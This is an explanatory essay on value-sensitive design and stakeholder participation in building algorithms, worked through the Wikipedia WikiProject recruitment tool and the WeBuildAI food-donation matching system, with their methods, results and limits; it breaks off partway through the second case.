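# Value-sensitive design and stakeholder input in building algorithms: methods, cases and limits

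## What value-sensitive design asks of people who build algorithms

Value-sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical study to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, developed the method in the 1990s and tried it on web browsers, office displays and city planning software. Others have since applied it to algorithms, meaning here the computer procedures organisations use to rank applicants, predict risks or share out scarce goods. Builders who follow the method involve the people who will use an algorithm, and the people it will affect, before they fix its goal, and continue to involve them through testing and use.

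In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible system design. Friedman first used the name in a 1996 article. In 1999, Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab.

The founders of value-sensitive design use the word "value" broadly. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples including friendship, clean air and morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) adds a focus on ethics and morality. This matters because a team that only collects what people hold important will also collect some prejudices. Van de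 Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that some people find it important to treat others differently by race, gender or age, which does not make discrimination morally valuable. Van de Poel therefore wants designers to examine the reasons behind a stated value through joint deliberation, rather than simply deciding themselves or letting their clients decide.

### Three kinds of investigation

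Value-sensitive design involves three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a technology will affect, which values are at stake, and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments, or observation of what people do rather than what they say. In a technical investigation, they focus on the technology itself, either examining how existing features help or hinder a value or building new features to support it.

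An early project on web browsers shows how the three inform one another. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later, and in the 1990s most people accepted cookies without knowing it. According to Friedman and colleagues, the team began with the conceptual question of what informed consent would require online. They settled on five criteria, drawing partly on the ethics of research with human subjects: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement.

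They then assessed Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against those criteria, following each browser over five years from 1995. Cookies became more visible in that time, and users gained more options. But the browsers still did not tell users about the harms and benefits of a particular cookie, and in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie by default.

Next the team redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. A sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and clicking an entry opened the controls for that cookie. Trials of the design showed that people who face constant requests for consent grow numb to them and start clicking by rote, which the original analysis had missed. A browser can therefore undermine consent by asking for it too often. The team therefore added a sixth criterion,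 minimal distraction, to its definition of informed consent, and the software then had to meet it.

### Stakeholders and the tensions between them

Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by the system without using it. With computerised medical records, doctors, nurses and insurers are direct stakeholders and patients are indirect ones. Friedman and colleagues observe that designers have often served the direct stakeholders while paying too little attention to patients' privacy. The same distinction applies to many algorithms that sort people, where the official who reads the score is a direct stakeholder and the applicant affected by the result is an indirect one.

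In one study, the founders of value-sensitive design gave office workers a large screen showing a live view of a nearby plaza, hoping it would provide some of the benefits of a real window. The people crossing the plaza had not agreed to be shown, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were worried about their privacy, whether the pictures went to a local office or to Tokyo, and to one viewer or to millions. A study of only the office workers would have missed these concerns.

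It is hard to decide who counts as an indirect stakeholder, however. UrbanSim simulates how a city region will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Its direct stakeholders are planning staff and officials, and its indirect stakeholders include residents, businesses and neighbourhood associations. In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, Borning, Friedman and Kahn noticed that land use also affects greenhouse gases, which would make everyone on Earth, and every future generation, a stakeholder. They concluded that designers must judge how strongly each group is affected and set a cutoff. Critics of the stakeholder concept have since pressed this concession.

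A value tension is a conflict between values, or between stakeholders, that a design choice must settle. Van de Poel distinguishes the two because they need different remedies. A lighter car burns less fuel but leaves less room for airbags, so sustainability and safety conflict even for a designer who cares about both. The designer can weigh the values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, reinterpret one of them, or look for an invention that removes the conflict. When stakeholders disagree, they can negotiate, but the result may reflect the wishes of the most powerful.

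One procedure for handling disagreements of this kind is called "value dams and flows". Designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects to (the dams), then favour the options that many people like (the flows). Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7 to 10 per cent, and they call the right figure an open question. The choice matters because a threshold in that range lets one in ten stakeholders block a feature, but not a group of one in fifty, even if the feature would badly harm them.

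### From a value to a line in the specification

Programmers cannot implement a value such as privacy or autonomy directly. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026) notes that the original value-sensitive design method contained no concrete procedure for turning values into design requirements. Van de Poel's value hierarchy fills this gap. It places the value at the top, then norms that state what respecting the value means in a particular setting, and then requirements that an engineer can build and check.

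A line from IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, suits an algorithm that recommends a course of action:

- **Value:** the user's autonomy.
- **Norm:** do not steer the user's decision in a particular direction.
- **Requirement:** always show the available options, with the pros and cons of each.

Each level of the hierarchy serves the one above it, but Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) stress in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* that the lower levels cannot be deduced from the higher ones. Someone could accept the value and the norm and still reject the requirement because they think a farmer who must compare forty options is no freer than one who sees a single recommendation. The hierarchy is useful largely because it shows where such a disagreement lies.

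Disagreement can also begin at the top level, over what a value means. Van de Poel gives the example of a health app whose makers all agree to protect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees which data, and a database that records their decisions. If it means that information flows only where social norms allow, such as to a user's doctor but not their employer, the makers must first identify those norms and then build them into the app.

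Engineers may fully meet a requirement and still fail to support the value behind it. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) examines the algorithm that assigned pupils to schools in San Francisco. In practice, the algorithm did not support the values its designers intended, and the school district went on to redesign it. More generally, Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen explain in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design* that an application's ethical value comes from both its designed properties and the way people use it. Van de Poel finds no good method for confirming that a design embodies the intended values, and few well-evaluated projects that carried several values through a whole design process.

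### Where an algorithm contains a value choice

Builders of an algorithm make value choices at many points, including some that look purely technical. Risk scores for opioid misuse make a convenient illustration. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, describe systems that score patients on their medical history and also on facts with no necessary link to their drug use, such as a criminal record or a past sexual assault. The builders of such a score would face at least these choices:

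| Choice | What the builders must settle |
|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Do doctors need a score, or more time with each patient? |
| Objective | Should the score predict addiction, overdose, or any prescription pattern that looks like misuse? |
| Data | Whose records go in, and who decided which past patients counted as misusers? |
| Features | May the score use a past assault if doing so improves the prediction? |
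| Error trade-off | Is it worse to refuse pain relief to a patient who needs it or to miss a developing addiction? |
| Threshold | At what score does the doctor see a warning? |
| Use | Does the doctor treat the score as one piece of evidence or as the answer? |
| Appeal | Can a patient see the score, dispute it and have it corrected? |

The right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Suppose the score is a reliable probability *p*, so that about one in five patients who score 0.2 develop the problem. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed case, and assume correct decisions do no harm. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from flagging a patient and *pM* from not flagging, so flagging does less harm whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1.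 If the two are equally bad, it should be 0.5. A team that leaves its software at a default of 0.5 in effect treats the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without anyone having discussed it.

The first choice, whether to build at all, is the easiest to skip. Aizenberg and van den Hoven suggest separating an activity's goal from the human practice around it. For example, a university could have an algorithm draw up each student's course plan, and the plan might fit the student's grades and specialism. But meeting a human adviser also gives an anxious student some support, and may turn up an interest the student had not thought of pursuing. The university might therefore automate the plan and keep the meeting.

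Value-sensitive design asks teams to involve stakeholders in choosing what an algorithm predicts. In an ordinary machine-learning project, the team first picks an outcome that existing records happen to contain. It then gathers examples, trains a model to predict that outcome with as little error as possible, tests it on examples it has not seen, sets a threshold and hands the model over. If the team consults anyone outside, it tends to do so once it has a working model to show. People can then comment on the screen or the threshold, but the team has already chosen the objective and the data and decided to build the model. Zhu and colleagues set out a five-step method for applying value-sensitive design to algorithms in 2018. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) summarises it as a method in which stakeholders guide critical decisions throughout the machine-learning process.

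Designers cannot always consider values from the start. The opioid scores grew out of older, cruder record-keeping systems, so their designers had no chance to set out values before anything was built. Pozzi and Tacq argue that designers also need ways to intervene in systems already in use. The harm they fear most occurs during use, when a doctor believes the score over the patient's own account.

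### Who speaks for the stakeholders

Value-sensitive design is easy to confuse with participatory design, a similar but older tradition. Participatory design developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where co-determination laws gave workers a say in running their workplaces. Its practitioners make future users co-designers who share in the decisions, and they use techniques meant to even out power between workers and managers. Traditionally, they considered only the organisation that would use the system, and Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, find that this is still often the case in practice.

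Value-sensitive design considers more people but guarantees them less say. Designers may interview stakeholders, or only read about them, and then interpret their values for them. In UrbanSim, the team itself chose fairness, accountability and democracy as the values the simulation would explicitly support. Staff of the planning organisations took part in design discussions and workshops. But when Borning and colleagues wrote in 2004, the team had relied mostly on published research to learn about the wider public and had yet to conduct interviews. The team did refuse to rank the public's competing values, such as affordable housing and open space, and planned to let people judge each scenario by the measures they cared about. The designers also knew that they favoured the environment themselves, and Friedman and colleagues report that they held periodic design reviews to keep the simulation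 unbiased.

These safeguards depended on the designers' good faith. Borning and colleagues admit that appealing to a value's moral standing may fail when people with money and power oppose it, and that their method has much to learn from participatory design on this point. In a later critique with Michael Muller, summarised by Kegalle and colleagues, Borning objected that researchers had kept the authority to define what matters, and called for participants to have more agency.

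Stakeholders have design-level influence when they cause a change in a system's goal, data, rules or use, regardless of what the system understands. To have humanlike understanding, the system would need to understand what people mean and why it matters to them, well enough to apply their reasons to new cases.

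## Wikipedia's recruitment tool: the five-step method in use

*Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the five-step method together with a recruitment tool that recommends new members to WikiProjects, the groups of volunteer Wikipedia editors who look after a topic such as military history, medicine or video games. Members of a WikiProject share to-do lists, find collaborators and protect newcomers' work from editors who would undo it. English Wikipedia had about 2,157 WikiProjects at the peak, but by July 2017 only 506 were still active, and only 12 per cent of those had more than ten active members. Meanwhile, more than 38,000 new editors registered in an average month, too many for organisers to look through by hand.

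The method has five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders and find out what they value.
2. Choose algorithms that fit those values and build prototypes.
3. Work out with the community how to run the trial, recruit participants and collect feedback.
4. Put the algorithms to use, gather reactions and revise.
5. Evaluate the result by acceptance, accuracy and impact.

Machine-learning teams usually concentrate on accuracy in that last step. Zhu and colleagues also wanted to know whether stakeholders found the algorithm acceptable given their values, and how its use affected the community. They concede that all this takes more time and effort than training a model on old records.

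The team had practical reasons to be careful. Automated tools that undo bad edits had already driven away many well-meaning beginners. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, introduced an image viewer that hid authorship and licensing details, and editors fought over who had the right to decide on such changes. In 2017 the community added a policy warning that researchers who disrupt Wikipedia can lose their editing privileges. Editors could therefore stop the trial if they disliked it, a power few people affected by an algorithm have.

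### Whom the researchers asked

Zhu and colleagues identified three stakeholders: newcomers, WikiProject organisers, and the Wikipedia community as a whole, but consulted only the organisers directly. They posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. The questions covered how projects recruited, what organisers needed to know about a candidate, and whether they would want a system that recommended people. Twenty-nine of the 59 said explicitly that they were very interested in recruiting. The researchers had already settled on a recommendation system by the time they asked, so the organisers could welcome or reject the idea but did not come up with it.

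For the other two stakeholders, newcomers and Wikipedia as a whole, the team relied on earlier research. It showed that newcomers struggle to learn Wikipedia's practices and can get help in a WikiProject, and that Wikipedia was losing new editors at an unsustainable rate. This was a reasonable basis for a first design, but newcomers had no chance to say, for instance, whether they would welcome an invitation from a stranger. The team's summary of the work for GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, mentions interviews with newcomers, but these took place during the trial, after the prototypes had been built.

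Newcomers were indirect stakeholders because they received invitations but didn't use the tool. Builders of AI often leave such people out. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 projects that involved outsiders in building AI. The teams mostly recruited people who would use the system or workers who produced its data. Some left out groups who were harder to involve and less directly connected to the system, such as patients when the tool was for healthcare workers.

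The replies and the earlier research revealed two value tensions. Organisers tended to prefer editors with some experience, because they already knew the rules and could contribute at once, but Wikipedia as a whole needed to keep its beginners. The second tension was over what makes someone a good fit. Some organisers looked for an interest in the topic, while earlier research suggested that people also join and thrive in a group because they know its members. One military history editor wrote that contact with other members was "not enough to indicate interest".

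Organisers also said they did not want the system to invite people by itself. One said the aim was to help editors, "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". Several asked to see each candidate's editing record and the reason for the recommendation.

### From answers to design choices

The team used value dams and flows to turn these answers into a design. It first ruled out fully automatic invitations, because some organisers strongly objected to them. The system would only suggest names, and organisers would decide whom to invite. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many organisers objected or what share would have been enough to rule out automation, so the case does not help settle where to set the threshold for a dam.

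The team only partly followed the organisers' views on experience, keeping beginners in the pool because Wikipedia needed them. It defined inexperienced newcomers as editors with at least 5 but fewer than 100 edits, and experienced newcomers as those with at least 100 but fewer than 1,000. Both groups were new to WikiProjects, though not necessarily to Wikipedia. Everyone in the pool had made at least five edits in the previous month and had never edited the project's own page. The system ranked the two groups separately because experienced editors might have crowded out beginners in a single list.

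On fit, the team avoided choosing between the two views by running four algorithms side by side. Two measured interest and two measured relationships:

- **Rule-based:** counts a candidate's recent edits to articles within the project's scope.
- **Category-based:** describes the candidate and the project by 12 numbers each, one for every top-level Wikipedia category, and measures how similar the two profiles are.
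- **Social ties** (the team's "bonds-based" algorithm): counts the messages or other edits a candidate has left on current members' personal discussion pages.
- **Co-edit:** compares the articles a candidate has edited with those that current members have edited.

The co-edit score is easy to work out by hand. If *A* is the set of articles the candidate has edited and *B* the set a member has edited, the similarity is

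|*A* ∩ *B*| / (√|*A*| × √|*B*|)

where |*A* ∩ *B*| is the number of articles both have edited. Suppose a candidate has edited 25 articles, a member has edited 100, and they have 10 in common. The score is 10 / (5 × 10) = 0.2. If the member had edited 400 articles, the same overlap would give 10 / (5 × 20) = 0.1. The division matters because a very active member will share a few articles with almost anyone. A score of 1 would mean that the two had edited exactly the same articles.

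Each of the four algorithms is a formula that the researchers chose because of a theory about why people join groups, not a model trained on past decisions. The researchers could change a formula by editing a line or two, which made it much easier to act on organisers' comments than it would have been with a large trained model.

### Changes after each batch

For the third step, the researchers published their plan on Wikipedia's forums and mailing lists before starting, and used the comments to adjust the system and the study. Organisers signed up voluntarily. The lead researcher also used the *WikiProject report* (2017) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, to advertise for participants.

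The team then sent out four batches of recommendations over six months, with about 12 names for each project in a batch and a short survey. Organisers' reactions to the first batch led to three changes:

- The researchers rewrote the explanations. The originals drew on academic findings, for example that people with social ties to a project tend to stay, and organisers did not find them helpful. The new ones gave reasons specific to the candidate. A sample table in Chen and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, which uses superhero names in place of real ones, lists an editor who made 77 of 187 edits to the project's articles.
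- They filtered out editors with a record of blocks, bans or warnings, after organisers spotted vandals among the recommendations.
- They withdrew the category-based and social-ties algorithms, because some organisers found the reasoning behind them confusing.

After the second batch, the team raised the thresholds for a match. The rule-based algorithm, for instance, now required at least five edits to the project's articles in the previous month instead of one. The team also brought back the category-based algorithm with a new explanation, but did not report bringing back the social-ties algorithm.

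Organisers influenced the tool's design, and most of their influence improved it. The filter is the best example. The researchers' original system could recommend anyone who was active enough, and only people who knew the projects noticed what was wrong with some of the recommendations.

The loss of the social-ties algorithm is harder to judge because the team had good grounds for including it. Earlier research, using 15 years of records from more than a thousand WikiProjects, had found that newcomers did well in a project if they had strong personal connections to it or a strong interest in its topic. Organisers did not show that this was wrong, but the rationale confused them, and at least one doubted that social contact showed interest.

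Deferring to the organisers can still be defended. They decided whom to invite and then had to work with the recruits, so they probably would not have used a recommendation they did not believe in. Research also supported their instinct about interest. *Content is king, leadership lags*, a study of 30,000 new editors in 1,054 WikiProjects, found that people who had edited a project's articles before joining tended to stay longer and contribute more.

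But the organisers were only one of three stakeholders, and the change could hurt newcomers. Zhu and colleagues had listed "find familiar collaborators" as a benefit of matching people by relationships. A newcomer who knew several members but had made few edits on the topic was now less likely to get an invitation, and nobody had asked newcomers about the change.

The team rightly accepted that organisers wanted to choose their own members. But whether people with social ties stay longer is a factual question, and organisers could have been wrong about it. The team dropped the social-ties algorithm too early to find out. It could instead have rewritten the explanation, as it did for the category-based algorithm, or kept a few social-ties recommendations in each batch and checked how those recruits did.

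### Acceptance and accuracy

The evidence on acceptance is favourable but comes mostly from people who had volunteered. Organisers told the researchers that the tool found editors they would have missed, and some invited editors thanked them for getting in touch. An organiser of Women in Red, a project that writes articles about women, told The Signpost that the first lists were hard to interpret and included many people who had long written such articles and obviously did not want to join. Later lists contained more information about each person's interests, which helped. Twenty-six organisers from 39 projects signed up, but only 16, representing 18 projects, actively used the tool. Some of the others may have been busy, but interviewing them would have tested acceptance better than relying on praise from regular users.

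To assess accuracy, the team looked at how organisers judged the recommendations and whether they acted on them. The system made 385 recommendations. Organisers rated 229 of them for fit on a scale from 1 to 5, and sent 100 invitations.

| Candidates | Average rating | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based algorithm | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit algorithm | 2.76 | 28% |
| Category-based algorithm | 2.36 | 16% |
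| Social-ties algorithm | 2.33 | 22% |
| Experienced newcomers | 2.85 | 34% |
| Inexperienced newcomers | 2.88 | 32% |

The invitation rates in the table cannot all be shares of the 385 recommendations, because 100 invitations out of 385 is 26 per cent and Zhu and colleagues give an overall rate of 33 per cent. The rates probably cover only the recommendations that organisers rated.

Organisers rated recommendations from the rule-based algorithm, the simplest of the four, significantly higher than the rest, and the other three did not differ significantly from one another. The rule-based average of 3.24 was only a little above the midpoint of the scale, and the other three averages were below the midpoint. The published list of changes implies that the social-ties algorithm ran only in the first batch. If so, its test was unfair, because all its ratings date from before the explanations were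 improved and the filter for vandals was added.

These figures measure agreement with organisers, which is not quite the same as accuracy. An organiser who believes that only topic edits matter will rate an algorithm that counts topic edits highly, whether or not the people it finds become good members. Organisers also passed over 35 per cent of the candidates they had rated an excellent fit, and the researchers could not say why.

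In the survey, organisers tended to prefer experienced editors, but when they saw individual candidates, they rated and invited beginners and experienced editors almost equally. If the team had relied on the survey alone and removed beginners from the pool, it would have excluded people whom organisers were willing to invite. It was useful to collect both survey answers and responses to individual candidates, because what people say they want in general can be a poor guide to what they choose case by case.

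### Did the invitations work?

To measure impact, the researchers compared editors' activity in the week before and the week after they received a message. For editors who received none, they compared the weeks before and after the algorithms assessed them. "Suitable" means that at least one algorithm had matched the editor to a project in the study. The table gives the change in edits to the project's articles, calculated from the published statistical model.

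| Group | Experienced newcomers | Inexperienced newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, no contact (baseline) | −62% | −82% |
| Not suitable for any project | −98% | −99% |
| Recommended and invited by an organiser | −19% | −81% |
| Recommended but not invited | −67% | −91% |
| Sent a standard invitation by the researchers | −67% | −88% |
| Sent a thank-you note by the researchers | −96% | −66% |

Activity fell in every group. New editors often drift away, and the algorithms tended to select people who had just been busy on a topic, many of whom would have slowed down anyway, so the useful comparison is with the baseline group. Project edits fell by 19 per cent among experienced newcomers whom an organiser invited, compared with 62 per cent in the baseline group. This difference is large but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 74 percentage points. Among inexperienced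 newcomers, the invited and baseline groups were practically the same.

Only the editors who were not suitable for any project differed significantly from the baseline. The results for thank-you notes show how noisy the data are. Experienced editors who were thanked seem to have done much worse than the baseline and inexperienced ones better, but both differences could be due to chance.

The team also checked whether invited editors were only moving their effort from one part of Wikipedia to another. It found no sign of this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. For experienced newcomers, the confidence interval for the change in their other edits, relative to the baseline, includes a fall of 97 percentage points and a rise of 204.

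The invitation itself may not have caused the 43-point difference between invited editors and the baseline group, because organisers chose whom to invite. They could open a candidate's discussion page with one click, look through the history and pick the most promising people, who might have kept editing anyway. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer three other possible explanations: the organiser may have helped the new member after the invitation, the organiser's standing may have motivated the editor, or the personal wording may have made the difference, as most organisers rewrote the standard message.

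The candidates whom organisers did not invite offer a rough check on whether the invitations worked. If invitations did nothing and organisers picked the keenest people, the uninvited candidates should have done clearly worse than the baseline group, which contained keen and less keen editors alike. Organisers invited about a third of the experienced candidates. For the recommended group as a whole to match the baseline, the uninvited candidates' edits would have had to fall by about 84 per cent, and they fell by only 67 per cent. This suggests that the invitation, or what followed it, helped. But the margin of error includes 84 per cent, and the tool had shown organisers its top-ranked candidates, who may have been keener than the baseline group from the start.

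The researchers did choose at random who received their own standard invitations, and those had no detectable effect. In a larger trial, with 57,084 new accounts on French Wikipedia, ready-made welcome messages also did not significantly improve retention, even when they offered help from a human mentor (Bayer, 2021). So organisers may have been right to object to automatic invitations. The researchers' own trial cannot confirm this, however, because their messages differed from the organisers' in several ways at once. They were impersonal, they came from someone outside the project, and the study's rules kept the researchers from answering replies.

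Zhu and colleagues suggest a better experiment, in which organisers would mark everyone they wanted to invite and the researchers would randomly assign each person a personal invitation, a standard one, a thank-you note or nothing. Any difference between the groups would then come from the message and its follow-up.

Inviting beginners made no measurable difference, although the team had kept them in the pool to benefit Wikipedia and organisers had invited them as readily as anyone else. One beginner replied that they could not help because they could not find the project page. The researchers concluded that such editors probably need to learn the basics first, and proposed sending them to the Teahouse, Wikipedia's help forum for new editors, before any project approaches them. Interviewing a few beginners in the first step might have revealed this problem before the trial. *Modeling Assumptions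 Clash with the Real World* cites the tool as an example of an algorithm that its community found acceptable and helpful but that still had unanticipated shortcomings.

### Later uses and open difficulties

Since 2018, researchers have mostly used the method to study values and have seldom gone on to build and test a system. Chen and Zhu recommend the same five steps for educational software, such as a system that forms study groups in online courses, but their only example of the full process is the Wikipedia tool. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* cites the method as a precedent. Its researchers learned about prayer from the diaries of eight Korean Christians, then showed 21 people four imaginary AI aids. They treated a preference for praying without AI as a legitimate outcome, whereas the Wikipedia team had assumed from the start that it would build something.

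The largest follow-up concerns the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), a machine-learning system that predicts whether an edit to Wikipedia is damaging. According to the grants database Grantome, the US National Science Foundation awarded $500,000 in 2019 to develop a general version of the method by redesigning ORES. For *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who built, used or studied the system. The interviewees agreed on five values, including less maintenance work for volunteers, a human with the final say, and a better welcome for newcomers. The study produced recommendations for designers but no redesigned ORES.

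This later work is relevant to three difficulties that Zhu and colleagues ran into. One is explaining an algorithm well enough for stakeholders to judge it. The Wikipedia team failed to do this for its social-ties algorithm, even though the algorithm only counted messages, and a trained model is far harder to explain.

In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) built a range of models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. They used a display to let people compare the consequences of choosing each model, rather than explaining how a single one worked. In their data, for example, reducing the gap in errors between Black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651. People without technical training understood such trade-offs much better after using the display. Almost half of the participants also changed how much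 they trusted prediction algorithms, some trusting them more and others less.

It is also hard to translate what people say into changes to a model, because there is no general guide for turning stakeholders' reasons into the statistical patterns a model finds. In the recruitment tool, organisers' complaints about vandals led to a filter for blocks, bans and warnings. Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, thought it unfair to judge an edit by its author's past warnings, so he left that information out of the system. He estimated that this nearly doubled the number of edits volunteers had to review.

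A well-meant design can also lose its values later. One developer connected ORES to a program that automatically undid edits on Spanish Wikipedia, without adjusting the confidence level. The program was wrong about three times in four and ran for weeks because the community could not turn it off. Smith and colleagues therefore want designers to build values into the screens and working routines around a model as well as the model itself. They also suggest letting communities request a version in their own terms, such as one that wrongly flags as few newcomers as possible while keeping total errors below 10 per cent.

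The last difficulty is aggregation, or combining people's differing preferences into one design. The recruitment tool largely avoided it, because organisers who disagreed about fit could each pick from the same mixed list. Most algorithms that affect a whole community do not allow this. A single ORES model, for example, must either include past warnings or leave them out. Better explanations do not remove the problem and may reveal more disagreement. Yu and colleagues found that people who understood the trade-offs still chose very different models.

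One response is to record the disagreement. *Wikibench* (2024), a system for Wikipedia editors, lets a community assemble the examples used to evaluate an AI model, with data showing where members agree, disagree or are unsure. Somebody must still decide what the model should do in the disputed cases. Zhu and colleagues also ask, but do not answer, how to treat stakeholders who take part at different stages and to different degrees, as the organisers and newcomers did here. Formal voting is one possible answer.

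## A food charity's matching algorithm: stakeholders' models that vote

412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops, caterers and universities and passes it on to food pantries, homeless shelters and similar organisations. Over a year, its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped researchers build an algorithm to choose who should receive each donation. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how each participant built a small model of their own views and how the models then voted on every donation.

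The Wikipedia team had interpreted organisers' comments and decided for itself how to act on them. Lee and colleagues wanted stakeholders to set the algorithm's objective directly, with a voting rule to settle their disagreements.

### Need and driving distance

When a shop has food to donate, it phones the charity. A dispatcher chooses a recipient and posts the delivery on an app, where a volunteer claims it. By the time of the study, a dispatcher could have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day. An earlier interview study, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017), reported that dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, sending food to organisations they happened to remember or that usually answered the phone. About 20 per cent of recipients got 70 per cent of the donations.

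The charity hoped an algorithm would reduce the dispatchers' workload and distribute food more fairly. It had decided to build one before the interviews began, so stakeholders had a say in how the algorithm would work but not in whether to build it.

The main value tension was between equity, which Lee and colleagues define as giving to recipients in greater need, and efficiency, which they measure by distance. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time but favours organisations in wealthier areas, where donors often are. Sending it where need is greatest may mean longer trips, and the charity must then work harder to find drivers. Staff were unsure how to balance equity and efficiency.

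### Choosing the factors

In the 2017 interviews, people looked at three simple policies: give to the nearest organisation, pick one at random, or pick at random but give needier organisations a better chance. They could choose one, mix them or invent their own, and they ranked possible signs of need. The researchers later took the factors that people had mentioned most often and kept those with reliable data, which left eight:

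- travel time from the donor
- the number of people the organisation serves each month
- median income in the neighbourhood it serves
- the poverty rate there
- access to fresh food there
- weeks since its last donation
- its total donations over the past three months
- whether the food is common, such as bread, or less common, such as meat

This choice limited the rest of the process, because participants could weigh only the factors on the list. People had also mentioned how quickly an organisation could hand food out, which matters when the food is about to expire, but none of the eight factors measures it. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudiced answers. That was a sensible precaution, but it was the researchers' own decision. WeBuildAI grew out of a voting system for the dilemmas of driverless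 cars. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), who designed that system, had warned in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that choosing the features would be a major issue for any method of this kind.

### Learned models and written rules

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions on a computer. Each question described two imaginary recipients by the factors above and asked which should get the donation. The researchers then fitted a preference model to each person's answers. The model gives every recipient *x* a score:

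score(*x*) = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the factors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each β is the weight that this person gives to one factor. People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the model adds random variation to each score, following a bell curve. If the variation is scaled as in Procaccia (2026), *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the researchers, the probability that the person prefers *x* to *y* is

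P(*x* over *y*) = Φ(score(*x*) − score(*y*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same and approaches 1 as the first pulls ahead.

Suppose someone's weights are 3 for poverty and −1 for travel time. One recipient is 0.3 higher than another on the poverty scale and 0.4 higher on the travel scale, and they are otherwise alike. The difference in their scores is 3 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the predicted probability that this person chooses the poorer, more distant recipient is Φ(0.5), or about 69 per cent. A computer fits the model by searching for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

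Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a linear model cannot express because it gives size a single weight. The researchers tried curved versions, which matched the shape of people's views better but predicted their choices slightly less well, probably because each person had given so few answers. Neural networks and decision trees did no better. The team kept the linear model, partly because it was the easiest to explain, and accepted that it would misstate some participants' views on size.

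In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, using printed cards to assign points to each factor, such as more points for a higher poverty rate. They each tried their rule on three to five pairs and adjusted it. A written rule can give medium-sized organisations the most points, or ignore size. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 paired questions to retrain their learned models.

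In the third session, participants compared the two models. Each participant answered 50 new questions, and a researcher showed them both models as graphs, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y". They went through every question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who reached this session, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

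Across the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83 per cent of the new answers, and the written rules 78 per cent. The learned model was more accurate for ten people and less accurate for three, with one tie. For one volunteer, the learned model was right 56 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, while the written rule was right 80 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the learned models because many people had retrained theirs after writing the rule, so the models reflected their latest thinking.

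### Why one participant chose the less accurate model

One of the five who chose a written rule was the director of a shelter and food pantry. His rule predicted 38 of his 50 answers (76 per cent), while the learned model predicted 45 (90 per cent). He chose the rule because he did not trust his answers and thought a policy should come from principles, not case-by-case decisions.

His choice was reasonable, because the 90 per cent figure measures agreement with the answers he doubted. A model that copies someone's quick judgements will also copy their mistakes. Other participants also felt they had been inconsistent, especially in the first few questions. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing a rule that size should not matter.

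But written rules can also be wrong. People may forget a factor, or give it a weight whose effects they would dislike in a real case. Similarly, the Wikipedia organisers said they preferred experienced editors, but this preference faded once they saw actual candidates. Lee and colleagues hoped participants would approach what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. The director had done part of this, since he had seen the 12 answers that his rule got wrong and still preferred the rule. He was then asked to choose between two finished models. It might have been better to ask him, for each of the 12, whether he wanted to change the rule or take back the answer.

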